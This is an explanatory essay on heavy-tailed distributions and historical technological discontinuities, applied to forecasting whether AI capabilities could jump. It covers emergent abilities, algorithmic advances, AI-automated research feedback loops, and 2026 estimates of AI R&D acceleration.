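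Citations measure attention, which is only loosely related to scientific progress. Well-known papers can attract more citations because researchers find and cite them more easily. Discoveries may cascade for a different reason. Flyvbjerg and colleagues mention the suggestion that leading scientists work on several related projects at once, so a breakthrough in one leads to breakthroughs in the others.

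### Are these really power laws?

Clauset and colleagues showed that a straight line on logarithmic axes, the traditional sign of a power law, is unreliable evidence for one. Their method estimates the exponent and where the tail begins, then tests whether a power law fits acceptably. Finally, it compares the power law with alternatives by checking which makes the observed data more probable and whether the difference is too large to be chance.

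They applied it to 24 data sets that people had described as power laws. Seven did not fit one, including the fortunes of the richest Americans, which Newman had earlier treated as a power law. The other 17 were consistent with a power law, but the evidence was convincing for only one, the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*. They could rule out a lognormal in just one of the 24 cases. A power law and a lognormal were equally plausible for wars, terrorist attacks and citations. For software costs, however, Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that a power law fitted their data clearly better than a lognormal.

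The exact shape of the distribution often matters less to a forecaster than whether its tail is heavy. In the terrorism data, switching from a power law to a lognormal lowered the estimated chance from 30% to 11%, while relying on the frequency of past attacks of that size would have lowered it to zero. The exact shape matters more for events far larger than any on record.

Physical limits are a more serious objection to extending a power law. In nine of the 24 data sets, including earthquakes, forest fires and solar flares, Clauset and colleagues found that a power law with a cut-off fitted clearly better than a pure one. The cut-off multiplies the probability density by e^(−λx), so the distribution looks like a power law while x is well below 1/λ but falls exponentially at larger values. The exponent for solar flares is below 1, so their mean would be infinite if the power law never ended.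 A forecaster who ignores a cut-off predicts extremes that are too large or too frequent, which is the opposite of the mistake made by relying on past averages.

### Warning signs to check in AI

The fields where base rates failed most badly have several features in common. The table turns them into questions about AI.

| Warning sign | Example | Question for AI |
|---|---|---|
| One event multiplies or sets off others | A software fault spreads to linked components; an infected person infects several more | Does one advance make further advances faster, or improve many abilities at once? |
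| The record is short compared with the time between extremes | Wars with 5 million deaths came 93 years apart on average | If large jumps happen, would the available years of data probably include one? |
| Any ceiling is far above past cases | No epidemic has come close to killing everyone | Does the measure stop at a fixed score, such as 100% on a test, or can it keep rising? |
| The number of chances is growing | Deadly terrorist attacks rose about twentyfold in seven years | Are more teams and experiments producing opportunities for a jump? |

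The answer to the third question depends on the measure as well as the technology. A system that scores 95% on a test can gain only five more points, however much it improves, while the length of the tasks it can complete has no such limit. The same advance could look small in test scores but enormous in task length.

None of these signs proves that a tail is heavy enough to matter. Citation counts grow multiplicatively and have no nearby ceiling, yet their average is fairly easy to estimate because their power-law exponent is above 2. Researchers also tend to study fields already known for their extremes, so these cases can't show how often a field with every warning sign lacks such a heavy tail.

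## How often technologies have jumped ahead of their past trend

Past technologies resemble AI more closely than wars or epidemics do, and researchers can count jumps directly from their records. Most of the debate draws on *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a set of case studies by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI.

### Measuring a jump in years

For each technology, the researchers chose a metric, such as the height of the tallest building, and tracked its record value over time. For each new record, they judged whether earlier progress looked linear or exponential and calculated its average yearly rate. They then divided the gain by that rate and subtracted the years since the previous record. Suppose the previous record was 600 units, set five years ago, and progress had averaged 2 units a year. A new record of 800 is a gain of 200 units, or 100 years of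 progress at the earlier rate. Subtracting the five years that passed gives a jump of 95 years.

AI Impacts counts a jump as substantial if it is at least ten years ahead of the past trend and large if it is at least 100. A jump is also "robust" if a researcher judged that the new record fell well outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend. A technology that stalls for a century and then returns to its earlier trend all at once doesn't count as jumping, because the calculation subtracts the century it spent stalled.

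Nuclear weapons put explosives thousands of years ahead of their earlier exponential trend. Relative effectiveness is the weight of TNT that would produce the same explosion as one unit of weight of the explosive. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) puts it at around 0.5 for the earliest explosives and 2 for the best ones before nuclear weapons. That is two doublings between about 800 and 1942, or one every 570 years. In 1945 the Fat Man atomic bomb reached about 4,500, which is 2,250 times the previous best, or 11.1 doublings. At the old rate, those doublings would have taken about 6,400 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates around 7,000 years.

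The result depends heavily on the assumed shape of the trend. If the trend is a straight line, relative effectiveness rose by 1.5 in about 1,100 years, and at that rate Fat Man came more than three million years early. Fat Man was a jump under either assumption, but the number of years depends too much on the assumption to measure the jump's size.

### What the count found

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in 21 areas of technology. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of ten years or more. There were 88 such jumps, and 39 of them were of a century or more. The 88 jumps came from 63 events, because one event can cause jumps in several trends. In most cases the trend before the jump was too noisy or sparse for the jump to be clear, and AI Impacts judged only 20 of the 88 robust.

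Ten events caused large and robust jumps: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, Germany's long-range Paris Gun, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and a superconductor discovered in 1987. Other famous inventions, including penicillin, caused no jump on the metrics examined. Computer chess progressed so smoothly that Grace remarks on a single point four years ahead of the trend.

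The jumps range in size from ten years to about 10,000. Up to a few thousand years, the sizes fit an extremely heavy-tailed power law with an exponent of about 0.35, but larger jumps are rarer than that power law would imply. Of the 88 jumps of at least ten years, 44% were of at least 100. If the same share held for each further tenfold increase, as it would under a power law, about 17 jumps would reach 1,000 years and about 8 would reach 10,000. The case studies list close to 20 jumps of roughly 1,000 years or more, but only the Eiffel Tower comes near 10,000, in two different trends.

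This is weak evidence that the gains themselves have a heavy tail. The same few events recur in several trends, and two early cotton gins that seem to be more than a thousand years ahead may only reflect gaps in the record. The method also divides by the earlier rate of progress, so a modest gain counts as an enormous jump if little had happened before it. The Eiffel Tower was about twice as tall as the tallest pyramid, but it counts as a 10,000-year jump because the all-time height record had risen by less than 20% in more than four thousand years. Testing whether the gains are heavy-tailed would require studying the small steps as well as the jumps, and Grace lists that as an open question.

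### From a list of jumps to a base rate

About a third of the trends (32%) had at least one large, robust jump. The researchers went looking for jumps, so this isn't a base rate for technology in general. They gathered around ninety suggestions from Facebook, Quora, a public bounty and image searches for graphs with abrupt rises (AI Impacts, 2019). They chose among these without a formal procedure, left about fifty unfinished, and call the resulting frequency a loose upper bound. Some trends cover only short periods, which could hide jumps, but the selection probably affects the figure more.

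Nuño Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* tries to avoid this problem by using Wikipedia's histories of particular technologies, a list that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. Sempere read about 50 of them and judged that 19 technologies had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the technologies, or 24%, had a big jump. If a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, that leaves four in 50, or 8%, which Sempere rounds up to 10%.

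Sempere measured how long each technology with a big jump took to reach it, counting from 1750 or the technology's beginning, whichever was later. Leaving out printing, the average was 88 years, which implies a chance of about 1% a year for technologies that jump at some point. For any given technology, the chance of a large, robust jump is about 0.1% a year, the same as the average rate in AI Impacts' trends. But AI Impacts picked its trends for their jumps and should have found a higher rate, which makes the match less reassuring.

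Sempere's judgments are also subjective. *Added techprior database* (2020) gives a short reason for each, often based on little more than a Wikipedia article. The transistor is one of the twelve big jumps, although its entry reads only "Maybe". The 50 technologies include perpetual motion machines, which are impossible and so could not have shown a jump. Sempere counts the printing press as a big jump, but AI Impacts found the evidence too unclear. This was partly because book prices had fallen about as sharply not long before, when paper seems to have replaced parchment.

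The main dispute is over how broad the categories are. A member of the AI Impacts project replied to Sempere that some entries, such as robotics, contain many technologies, while others, such as condoms, contain few. A broad field will probably have a jump somewhere even if jumps in any one technology are rare, so Sempere's share of entries with jumps could be far too high for a single technology. Sempere checked this by sorting the list into broad and narrow categories. Big jumps appeared in 24% of each, although medium-sized jumps were nearly three times as common in the broad ones. The percentages imply that only five broad and seven narrow categories had big jumps, too few to settle the question.

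How broad a category a forecaster should use depends on the question. Broad categories are the better comparison for estimating the chance of a jump in some part of AI, but a jump in the general ability of the best systems is a narrower event. Sempere raised the estimate for AI to a 30% chance of a large, robust jump, with perhaps a 2% chance each year if one is coming, but admitted having no principled method for the adjustment.

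### The case for gradual progress

Google DeepMind's plan for developing advanced AI safely relies on jumps being unlikely. The plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities improve fairly smoothly as computing power, data and research effort increase. If this holds, developers could extrapolate trends and test their safeguards on each generation of systems, without having to prepare for arbitrarily capable ones.

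They start from the size of the effort, which involves billions of dollars a year and thousands of researchers. When so many people work toward one goal, they divide it into many subproblems. If overall progress requires solving all of them, slower progress on the others soon limits the benefit of a breakthrough on one. If solutions can substitute for one another, progress is the sum of many partly independent gains, and large swings in individual gains tend to cancel out. Researchers also try the easiest ideas first, so insights big enough to cause a jump become harder to find.

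The argument should hold for any heavily optimized technology, so Shah and colleagues check it against AI Impacts' findings and conclude that the base rate of large jumps is low. Their summary closely matches AI Impacts' page *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, which predates the full results and relies on about five verified examples. After AI Impacts had studied all 38 trends, Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than previously thought, "though still not that common".

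Other results from the investigation support the argument better. AI Impacts sorted its metrics by how closely they tracked the technology's purpose. Sixteen measured a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and these accounted for 73 of the 88 jumps and 32 of the 39 large ones. Six measured something nearer to overall performance, and none of those had a large jump. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it ran at a loss for years and never filled its holds. Engineers could build a ship that much larger partly because there was little demand for ships that big.

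Nuclear weapons fit the same pattern. They were thousands of times more powerful by weight than anything before them, but showed no clear improvement in power for the money. AI Impacts estimates that in 2014 dollars TNT cost about $10,000 a ton, while the first atomic bombs cost $16,800 for the same energy, or $111,000 with development costs included. The TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb, so the true gap was smaller. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* offers an explanation much like DeepMind's, that people search hardest for small improvements in whatever they care about most.

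But the link between effort and smoothness is still a conjecture. The evidence is only six performance trends, and Grace lists the effect of effort among the questions still to be checked. There are also counterexamples, such as ocean travel. Passenger liners had competed for a speed title and been getting faster for about eighty years when the first non-stop transatlantic flight beat them by more than a century of progress at their past rate.

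### When averaging fails

Whether many small gains average out depends on how heavy their tails are. Suppose overall progress is the average of 100 independent parts whose gains follow a power law with tail exponent α. The most likely way for the average to rise by a very large amount is for one part to gain 100 times that amount. For any given part, a gain 100 times as large is 100^α times less likely, but any of the 100 parts could produce it. The chance of a very large overall gain is therefore about 100^(1 − α) times the chance of an equally large gain in a single part.

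Averaging removes nearly all the risk of a jump when the tail exponent is 3, leaving a chance of 1 in 10,000, but hardly helps when the exponent is 1.2 and the chance is 40%. Shah and colleagues argue that summing many contributions reduces the variance of the total, but the variance is infinite when the exponent is 2 or less. Their conclusion assumes that the gains on individual subproblems are not too heavy-tailed, which is part of what a forecaster needs to find out.

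Their point about bottlenecks doesn't depend on the tail. If progress needs every part, even an enormous gain in one has little effect until the others catch up. But progress can also build up behind a bottleneck and then appear all at once. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 mph in 1903. Grace calculates that if it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in ship speeds. Aeroplanes kept getting faster, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly the roughly 1,600 miles across. The first to do so, in 1919, crossed about four times as fast as the best liner.

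Intercontinental missiles are a similar case. To cross the Atlantic without power for most of the flight, a missile has to travel at about 7,000 knots, so the first one to succeed was bound to be far faster than any aeroplane of the time. Grace points out that someone watching rockets improve could have predicted this jump. Forecasters may be able to predict jumps at other thresholds too, if they track the component that limits the rest.

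### Rare jumps can still matter

Rare jumps can still account for a substantial share of progress. In AI Impacts' data, large and robust jumps made up an average of 1.4% of the new data points in a trend but 14% of its total progress. In trends with at least one such jump, they made up 38% of progress. Progress was roughly as concentrated as scientific citations are, and far less concentrated than deaths in war. A forecaster who left out these jumps would underestimate progress by about 14% on average, and perhaps by less in trends that weren't selected for having jumps.

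Growth can also speed up or slow down around the time of a jump, and missing that change can cause a larger error than missing the jump itself. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump, though Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. After the 1987 superconductor, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year, compared with 0.41 before. The record for the brightest artificial light grew by about half a percent a year until 1943, when argon flashes, a new light source, put it roughly 1,000 years ahead of its trend. At the old rate, 1,000 years of progress is a gain of about 150-fold. Over the next 65 years, mostly thanks to lasers, the record grew by an average of 90% a year, for a total increase of about 10^18-fold. A forecaster who corrected for the jump but kept the old growth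 rate would still have been wrong by a factor of more than a million billion.

### Choosing what to measure

The same event can be an enormous jump on one measure and unremarkable on another.

| Event | Size on one measure | Size on another |
|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower, 1889 | About 10,000 years, against the tallest structures ever built | 54 years, against the tallest still standing |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | About 7,000 years, in energy per weight | No clear jump, in energy per dollar |
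| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | 2,085 years, for a short message | No gain, for a message of more than about 1,400 words |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | About 400 years, if ship size grew exponentially | 11 to 13 years, if it grew hyperbolically |

The number of jumps in altitude records also depends on what is counted. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2020) counts any object that people have sent upward and finds six jumps since 1783 that were more than ten years ahead of the past trend, the largest by 1,693 years. AI Impacts (2022) counts only people, including mountaineers, and finds one such jump since 1800, Yuri Gagarin's spaceflight, which was 23 years ahead of the trend.

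For the *Great Eastern*, the metric stays the same and only the assumed trend changes. A hyperbolic curve, which grows ever faster until it reaches infinity at a fixed date, fits the earlier growth of Royal Navy warships so well that all their jumps disappear. But it also predicted infinitely large ships by the late 1860s, and nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years. A researcher with enough freedom to choose the curve afterwards can explain away almost any jump, so forecasters should choose both the metric and the shape of the trend before they see the result.

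### Years or inputs

AI Impacts measures progress in calendar time, so its base rate can't directly test the claim Shah and colleagues make, which is about progress relative to inputs. They expect no large jump as long as computing power, data and research effort grow gradually, but they place no limit on how fast capabilities might improve in a given year. If AI systems took over much of AI research, for example, progress could jump ahead in calendar time but stay on trend relative to the effort behind it.

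Physicists mostly came to think nuclear weapons were possible around 1939, and the United States then spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars to build them. Research spending on explosives therefore surged just before the jump, so the jump doesn't contradict a claim that assumes gradual inputs. But AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* suggests that the money may have come because people could see a huge gain ahead. If a visible opportunity can attract a surge of funding, forecasters can't assume that inputs will stay gradual. To predict what AI will be able to do by a certain date, they have to forecast the inputs too.

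Measuring jumps in years of progress at the past rate also misses large ones in fast-moving fields. According to Shah and colleagues, the computing power used to train the leading AI systems grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024. At that pace, a sudden 10,000-fold increase would be less than seven years ahead of the trend, so it would not count among AI Impacts' 88 jumps. In explosives, where the trend was one doubling every 570 years, a gain of just over 1% would have counted.

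## What could make AI capability jump

The history of other technologies gives a rough base rate for jumps, but it can't show whether AI has the features that made progress in some fields so uneven. That depends on how AI improves. Large gains could come from tasks in which many steps must all go right, from rare research advances, or from AI systems that speed up AI research. All three can surprise forecasters, but not all of them produce heavy tails.

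### Tasks with many steps

Suppose a task has n steps, an AI system gets each one right with probability p, and a single error ruins the result. If errors are independent, the chance of completing the task is p^n. With 50 steps, raising p from 0.95 to 0.99 raises the chance of success from 8% to 61%. Someone who tried the system only on that task would see it go from nearly useless to fairly useful, although its accuracy on each step rose by just four percentage points.

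| Chance of error per step | Success on a 50-step task | Task length with 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 7 steps |
| 5% | 8% | 14 steps |
| 2% | 36% | 34 steps |
| 1% | 61% | 69 steps |
| 0.5% | 78% | 138 steps |
| 0.1% | 95% | 693 steps |

Since success on a fixed task can't exceed 100%, only task length could have a heavy tail. The task length at which a model succeeds half the time is about 0.69 divided by its error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the length. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) made this point and showed that ever-smaller gains in accuracy per step can produce exponential growth in task length. If the error rate falls by the same proportion every year, task length grows exponentially without any jumps, and trend extrapolation will predict that growth.

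Task length has a heavy tail only if the error rate could turn out to be extremely close to zero. Suppose a forecaster thinks the next system's error rate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2%. The chance that its task length exceeds x steps is then about 35/x, which is a power law with a tail exponent of 1 and an infinite mean. But this forecaster has assumed a 1% chance of an error rate below 0.02%. If the logarithm of the error rate follows a bell curve instead, task length is lognormal and its mean is finite.

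Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, argues more generally that crossing a threshold can produce a power-law-like tail. The argument assumes that the outcome grows without limit as some input approaches the threshold. Task length behaves this way as p approaches 1, but in Perrier's worked example the outcome grows with the square root of the distance past the threshold. It therefore starts small and becomes enormous only if the input goes far past the threshold, so any heavy tail in that example would have to come from the input.

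Real errors are not independent, which can make progress either slower or more sudden than the formula implies. Sinha and colleagues found that models make more mistakes when their context contains their earlier mistakes. Conversely, if a system checks its work and repairs four out of five errors, its effective error rate falls from 5% to 1%. Success on the 50-step task then rises from 8% to 61%, even though the system is no more accurate at each step before correction, so a forecaster who tracked only that accuracy would miss the jump.

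### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued about sharp gains like these since Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. The paper defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. In one example, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), when scores rose sharply.

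Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the choice of score often creates the apparent jump. If a five-digit answer earns credit only when every digit is right, a model that gets each digit right with probability p scores about p^5. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct answers, performance improved smoothly with size. With larger test sets, even the small models did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scores, one requiring an exact match and the other the correct multiple-choice option.

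Later work suggests that scoring does not explain the whole effect. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) related test results to a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain value, even when scoring gave partial credit. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) offered a way to predict such thresholds. Finetuning a small model on a task made the ability appear earlier, and in some cases the researchers could use this to predict whether a model trained with up to four times the computing power would have it.

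Schaeffer and colleagues are right that a sharp rise in a score need not mean a sharp change in the model. But giving partial credit doesn't remove the practical surprise, since a program with one serious error may be worthless to its user. A smoother measure helps a forecaster only if it exists before the threshold is reached, and sometimes one does. For example, OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power, according to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It is harder to predict what score a system will need on such a measure to be useful for a particular job.

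### Rare algorithmic advances

Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less computing power. If a few advances account for most of these savings, a forecaster who samples only ordinary advances will underestimate the total savings.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found this kind of concentration in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from an earlier estimate that algorithms made AI training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from small models one at a time and found that together these accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations from the literature added less than another tenfold. They could explain a much larger share of the total, 6,930-fold, only by allowing some gains to grow with the size of the training run. Most of that share came from one change, replacing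 LSTMs, an older design for processing text, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

An advance of this kind can account for most of the total without causing a jump. Suppose an old design needs twice as much computing power as a new one in small training runs, and that this ratio grows by a factor of 1.6 each time the runs become ten times larger. After a millionfold increase in computing power, the old design needs about 34 times as much as the new one. But at the fourfold yearly growth that Shah and colleagues reported, a millionfold increase takes ten years, so most of the new design's advantage arrives gradually over the years after its invention.

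Algorithms outside AI have improved unevenly too. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) traces the history of more than a hundred families of algorithms, each solving one type of problem. According to Forethought's summary of such results, for problems with very large data sets, close to half the families barely improved, while around a quarter doubled in efficiency at least once a year on average. The median improvement was 28% a year. A forecaster therefore needs to know which family AI resembles, but differences between families can't show whether progress within one comes in jumps.

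Improvements made after a model's main training can also be large. Forethought cites an analysis in which a single improvement often cut the computing power needed in a particular domain more than fivefold, and occasionally about a hundredfold. But the efficiency of training language models was already doubling roughly every eight months. At that rate, a fivefold gain is about 19 months of progress, and a hundredfold gain is less than four and a half years. A single advance would have to improve efficiency about 33,000-fold to meet AI Impacts' ten-year standard for a substantial jump.

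The evidence that gains are concentrated in a few advances is fairly good, but the evidence that yearly gains have a heavy tail is weak. There has been only one advance as large as the transformer, which is too little data to estimate a tail exponent, and its benefits spread over many years. The transformer does show that a list of typical innovations can leave out most of the eventual gain.

### Reasoning models

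The clearest recent advance is the reasoning model, which works through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. People had already been prompting ordinary models to do this. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely known model trained specifically to reason this way.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested how well different curves predicted held-out data on four measures of AI capability. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models. This looks more like a trend speeding up than a single jump. A forecaster who failed to predict the invention of reasoning models could still have corrected most of the error by updating the growth rate soon afterwards.

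The faster rate may not last. One part of reasoning training is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and the training process rewards successful attempts. *METR Time Horizons* argues that progress will slow again once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing power. Raising that share from 1% to 50% gives a developer 50 times as much computing power for reinforcement learning, but the share cannot grow that much again. After that, computing power for reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the total.

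### AI systems that do AI research

A better algorithm usually improves only the systems that use it. But if AI systems do AI research, an improvement in AI also increases the research effort available for the next improvement. In Forethought's model, AI has fully automated this research and the supply of computer hardware is fixed, so all further progress comes from software, meaning algorithms, training methods, data and the tools built around an AI model.

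Whether progress accelerates depends on the returns to research, r, the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Each improvement is harder to find than the last, but better software lets the same hardware do more research. If r is above 1, the extra research outweighs the diminishing returns, and progress keeps accelerating. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if r is below 1, growth slows.

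Forethought illustrates this with AI researchers that each write one paper a month. At first there is one researcher, and doubling efficiency requires two papers, so the first doubling takes two months. The same hardware can then run two researchers. If the next doubling requires six papers, it takes three months, but if it requires three, it takes a month and a half. If each doubling requires 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into eight months.

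More generally, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one. The table shows what this implies if the first doubling takes one month and r stays constant.

| Returns to research (r) | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Software improvement after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 13-fold |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 46-fold |
| 1 | The same | 4,096-fold |
| 1.1 | 0.94 times | About 2 million-fold |
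| 1.4 | 0.82 times | Unlimited after 5.6 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times | Unlimited after 3.4 months |

This process would give a forecast an extremely heavy tail. A modest range of values for r produces improvements from 13-fold to infinite, and any chance that r is above about 1.14 makes the expected improvement after a year infinite. Physical limits would eventually push r below 1 and cap the gain, but Forethought sees no good reason to think those limits lie just above the level of the first fully automated researchers. Growth is smooth at every point in the model, so none of this requires a sudden breakthrough.

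The evidence doesn't establish whether r is above 1. Epoch AI estimated r by comparing growth in efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. Its estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition (the central estimate in a range of 0.8 to 2.4), 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Forethought raised the likely range for AI to between 1 and 4 because these figures leave out improvements after training and entirely new abilities, then cut it to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed hardware. Both adjustments are rough judgments, and the final range includes both slowing progress and runaway growth.

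The second adjustment accounts for researchers' need for computing power to test their ideas. Past software progress took place while computing power was growing quickly, so crediting all of that progress to researchers makes r too high. Forethought answers that more efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. But the gains from the transformer suggest that some algorithms work only at large scale, and small experiments may not reveal them.

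Training time is another limit, because the largest models take months to train. Developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. For example, a 30-fold gain could cut training time to a third and still leave a tenfold gain for improving the model. Forethought expects this limit to delay runaway growth rather than prevent it, although it acknowledges that continued progress may need long training runs.

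### How much faster Anthropic is progressing

AI has not fully automated AI research, but it may already be speeding it up. The most detailed outside evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI systems. Over eleven weeks, METR staff examined internal data at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

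The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4.

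Whether progress looks like a single jump or a lasting acceleration can depend on which models the analysis includes. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest one jump, at the release of Claude Mythos, with no change in the trend before or after it. Adding the company's unreleased models makes a lasting acceleration look more likely. Outsiders usually see only the public models, so they may mistake a lasting acceleration for a single jump.

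Small differences in pace lead to large differences in outcome. A quantity that used to grow tenfold a year would grow 20-fold at 1.3 times the old pace, 100-fold at twice the pace and 1,000-fold at three times. METR's uncertainty about the pace therefore leaves a 50-fold range after one year.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other causes probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

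If the estimate is right, AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers far more than a doubling of progress suggests, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capabilities depend on computing power and software. If each supplied half of the old growth and computing power keeps growing at the same rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. Software progress depends on both researchers' work and experiments. If these matter equally and the computing power for experiments stays the same, a threefold speed-up requires nine times as much work, since the square root of nine is three.

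Cotra estimates that the necessary increase in research work was four to nine times at first, and is perhaps ten times now that researchers have used up the easier ideas. Anthropic staff informally reported an increase of about twelve times from internal models. These figures roughly agree, which is encouraging, but people can easily misjudge how much a tool helps them, and Cotra considers much higher or lower values plausible.

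*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) questions the assumption that computing power for experiments stayed the same. If AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Tripling progress then takes about 7.4 times as much labor if computing power is unchanged, but only 4.2 times as much if computing power doubles. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%.

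Tadepalli's argument is compatible with METR's finding about training, because experiments use a separate part of a company's computing power. The argument relies partly on what Anthropic had reason to do, so it doesn't prove that the share is that low. If it is right, though, continued acceleration will need more chips as well as better software, which makes runaway growth on fixed hardware less likely. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But a doubled pace is also compatible with an r below 1, since more research effort speeds up progress at first even when returns diminish quickly.

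### The AI Futures Project's forecast

Five days after METR published its estimate, the AI Futures Project used it to revise its own AI forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI has sped up Anthropic's progress to about 1.7 times its historical rate. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. The term means roughly that a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

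Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected a smaller speed-up, of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. These forecasters expected AI to speed up AI research but underestimated how soon the effect would become strong.

The new forecast combines several methods of estimating when AI will become a superhuman researcher. Extrapolating the recent improvement in AI systems' research judgment gives a date by the end of 2027, and extrapolating Anthropic's figures for the share of research tasks that AI performs gives late 2027. Assuming exponential growth in how much employees say AI helps them gives mid-2028. None of these three estimates includes further acceleration from automation, but the group's full model does. When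 Lifland and colleagues kept only the model's simulated histories that matched a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026, the median date was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May made the date later.

Agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it looks because they rely heavily on data from the same company and the same recent period. METR's estimate influenced the forecast most, and it could turn out to be closer to 1.3 than 2. The forecast responds to new evidence faster than a base rate from decades of AI research would, which helps if the pace has changed but makes the forecast less reliable if the last year was unusual.

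### Progress as a series of S-curves

A technology can also improve quickly at first and then level off, following an S-curve. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that AI's apparently exponential growth could be a few S-curves multiplied together. They used METR's data on the time horizon of 15 leading models, meaning the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. Their model is

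time horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

where base and reasoning each follow an S-curve over time, γ₁ and γ₂ are constants fitted to the data, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. Growth on each curve starts to slow at its inflection point. The fitted date was November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning.

They also prove that multiplying several S-curves can give roughly exponential growth until the last one levels off. On a logarithmic scale, each curve adds to the growth rate until its inflection point and contributes almost nothing afterwards. If four curves start out together, the growth rate falls in steps from four units to three, two, one and zero. Staggered S-curves can therefore hide a slowdown for a while. The theorem doesn't explain an acceleration, because the growth rate in it can only fall. The fitted model allows for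 one by adding the reasoning term when reasoning models appear.

The fit is weak evidence for a plateau. Ge and colleagues report an average squared error of 204 for their model and 340 for METR's exponential trend, but their model has more parameters, and they tested both on the data used to fit them. They also measured errors in minutes, while METR fitted its trend to the logarithms of time horizons. Measured in minutes, a 10% error on a 100-minute horizon counts for more than a tenfold error on a one-minute horizon, so the newest AI models dominate the comparison. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and present the plateau as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast.

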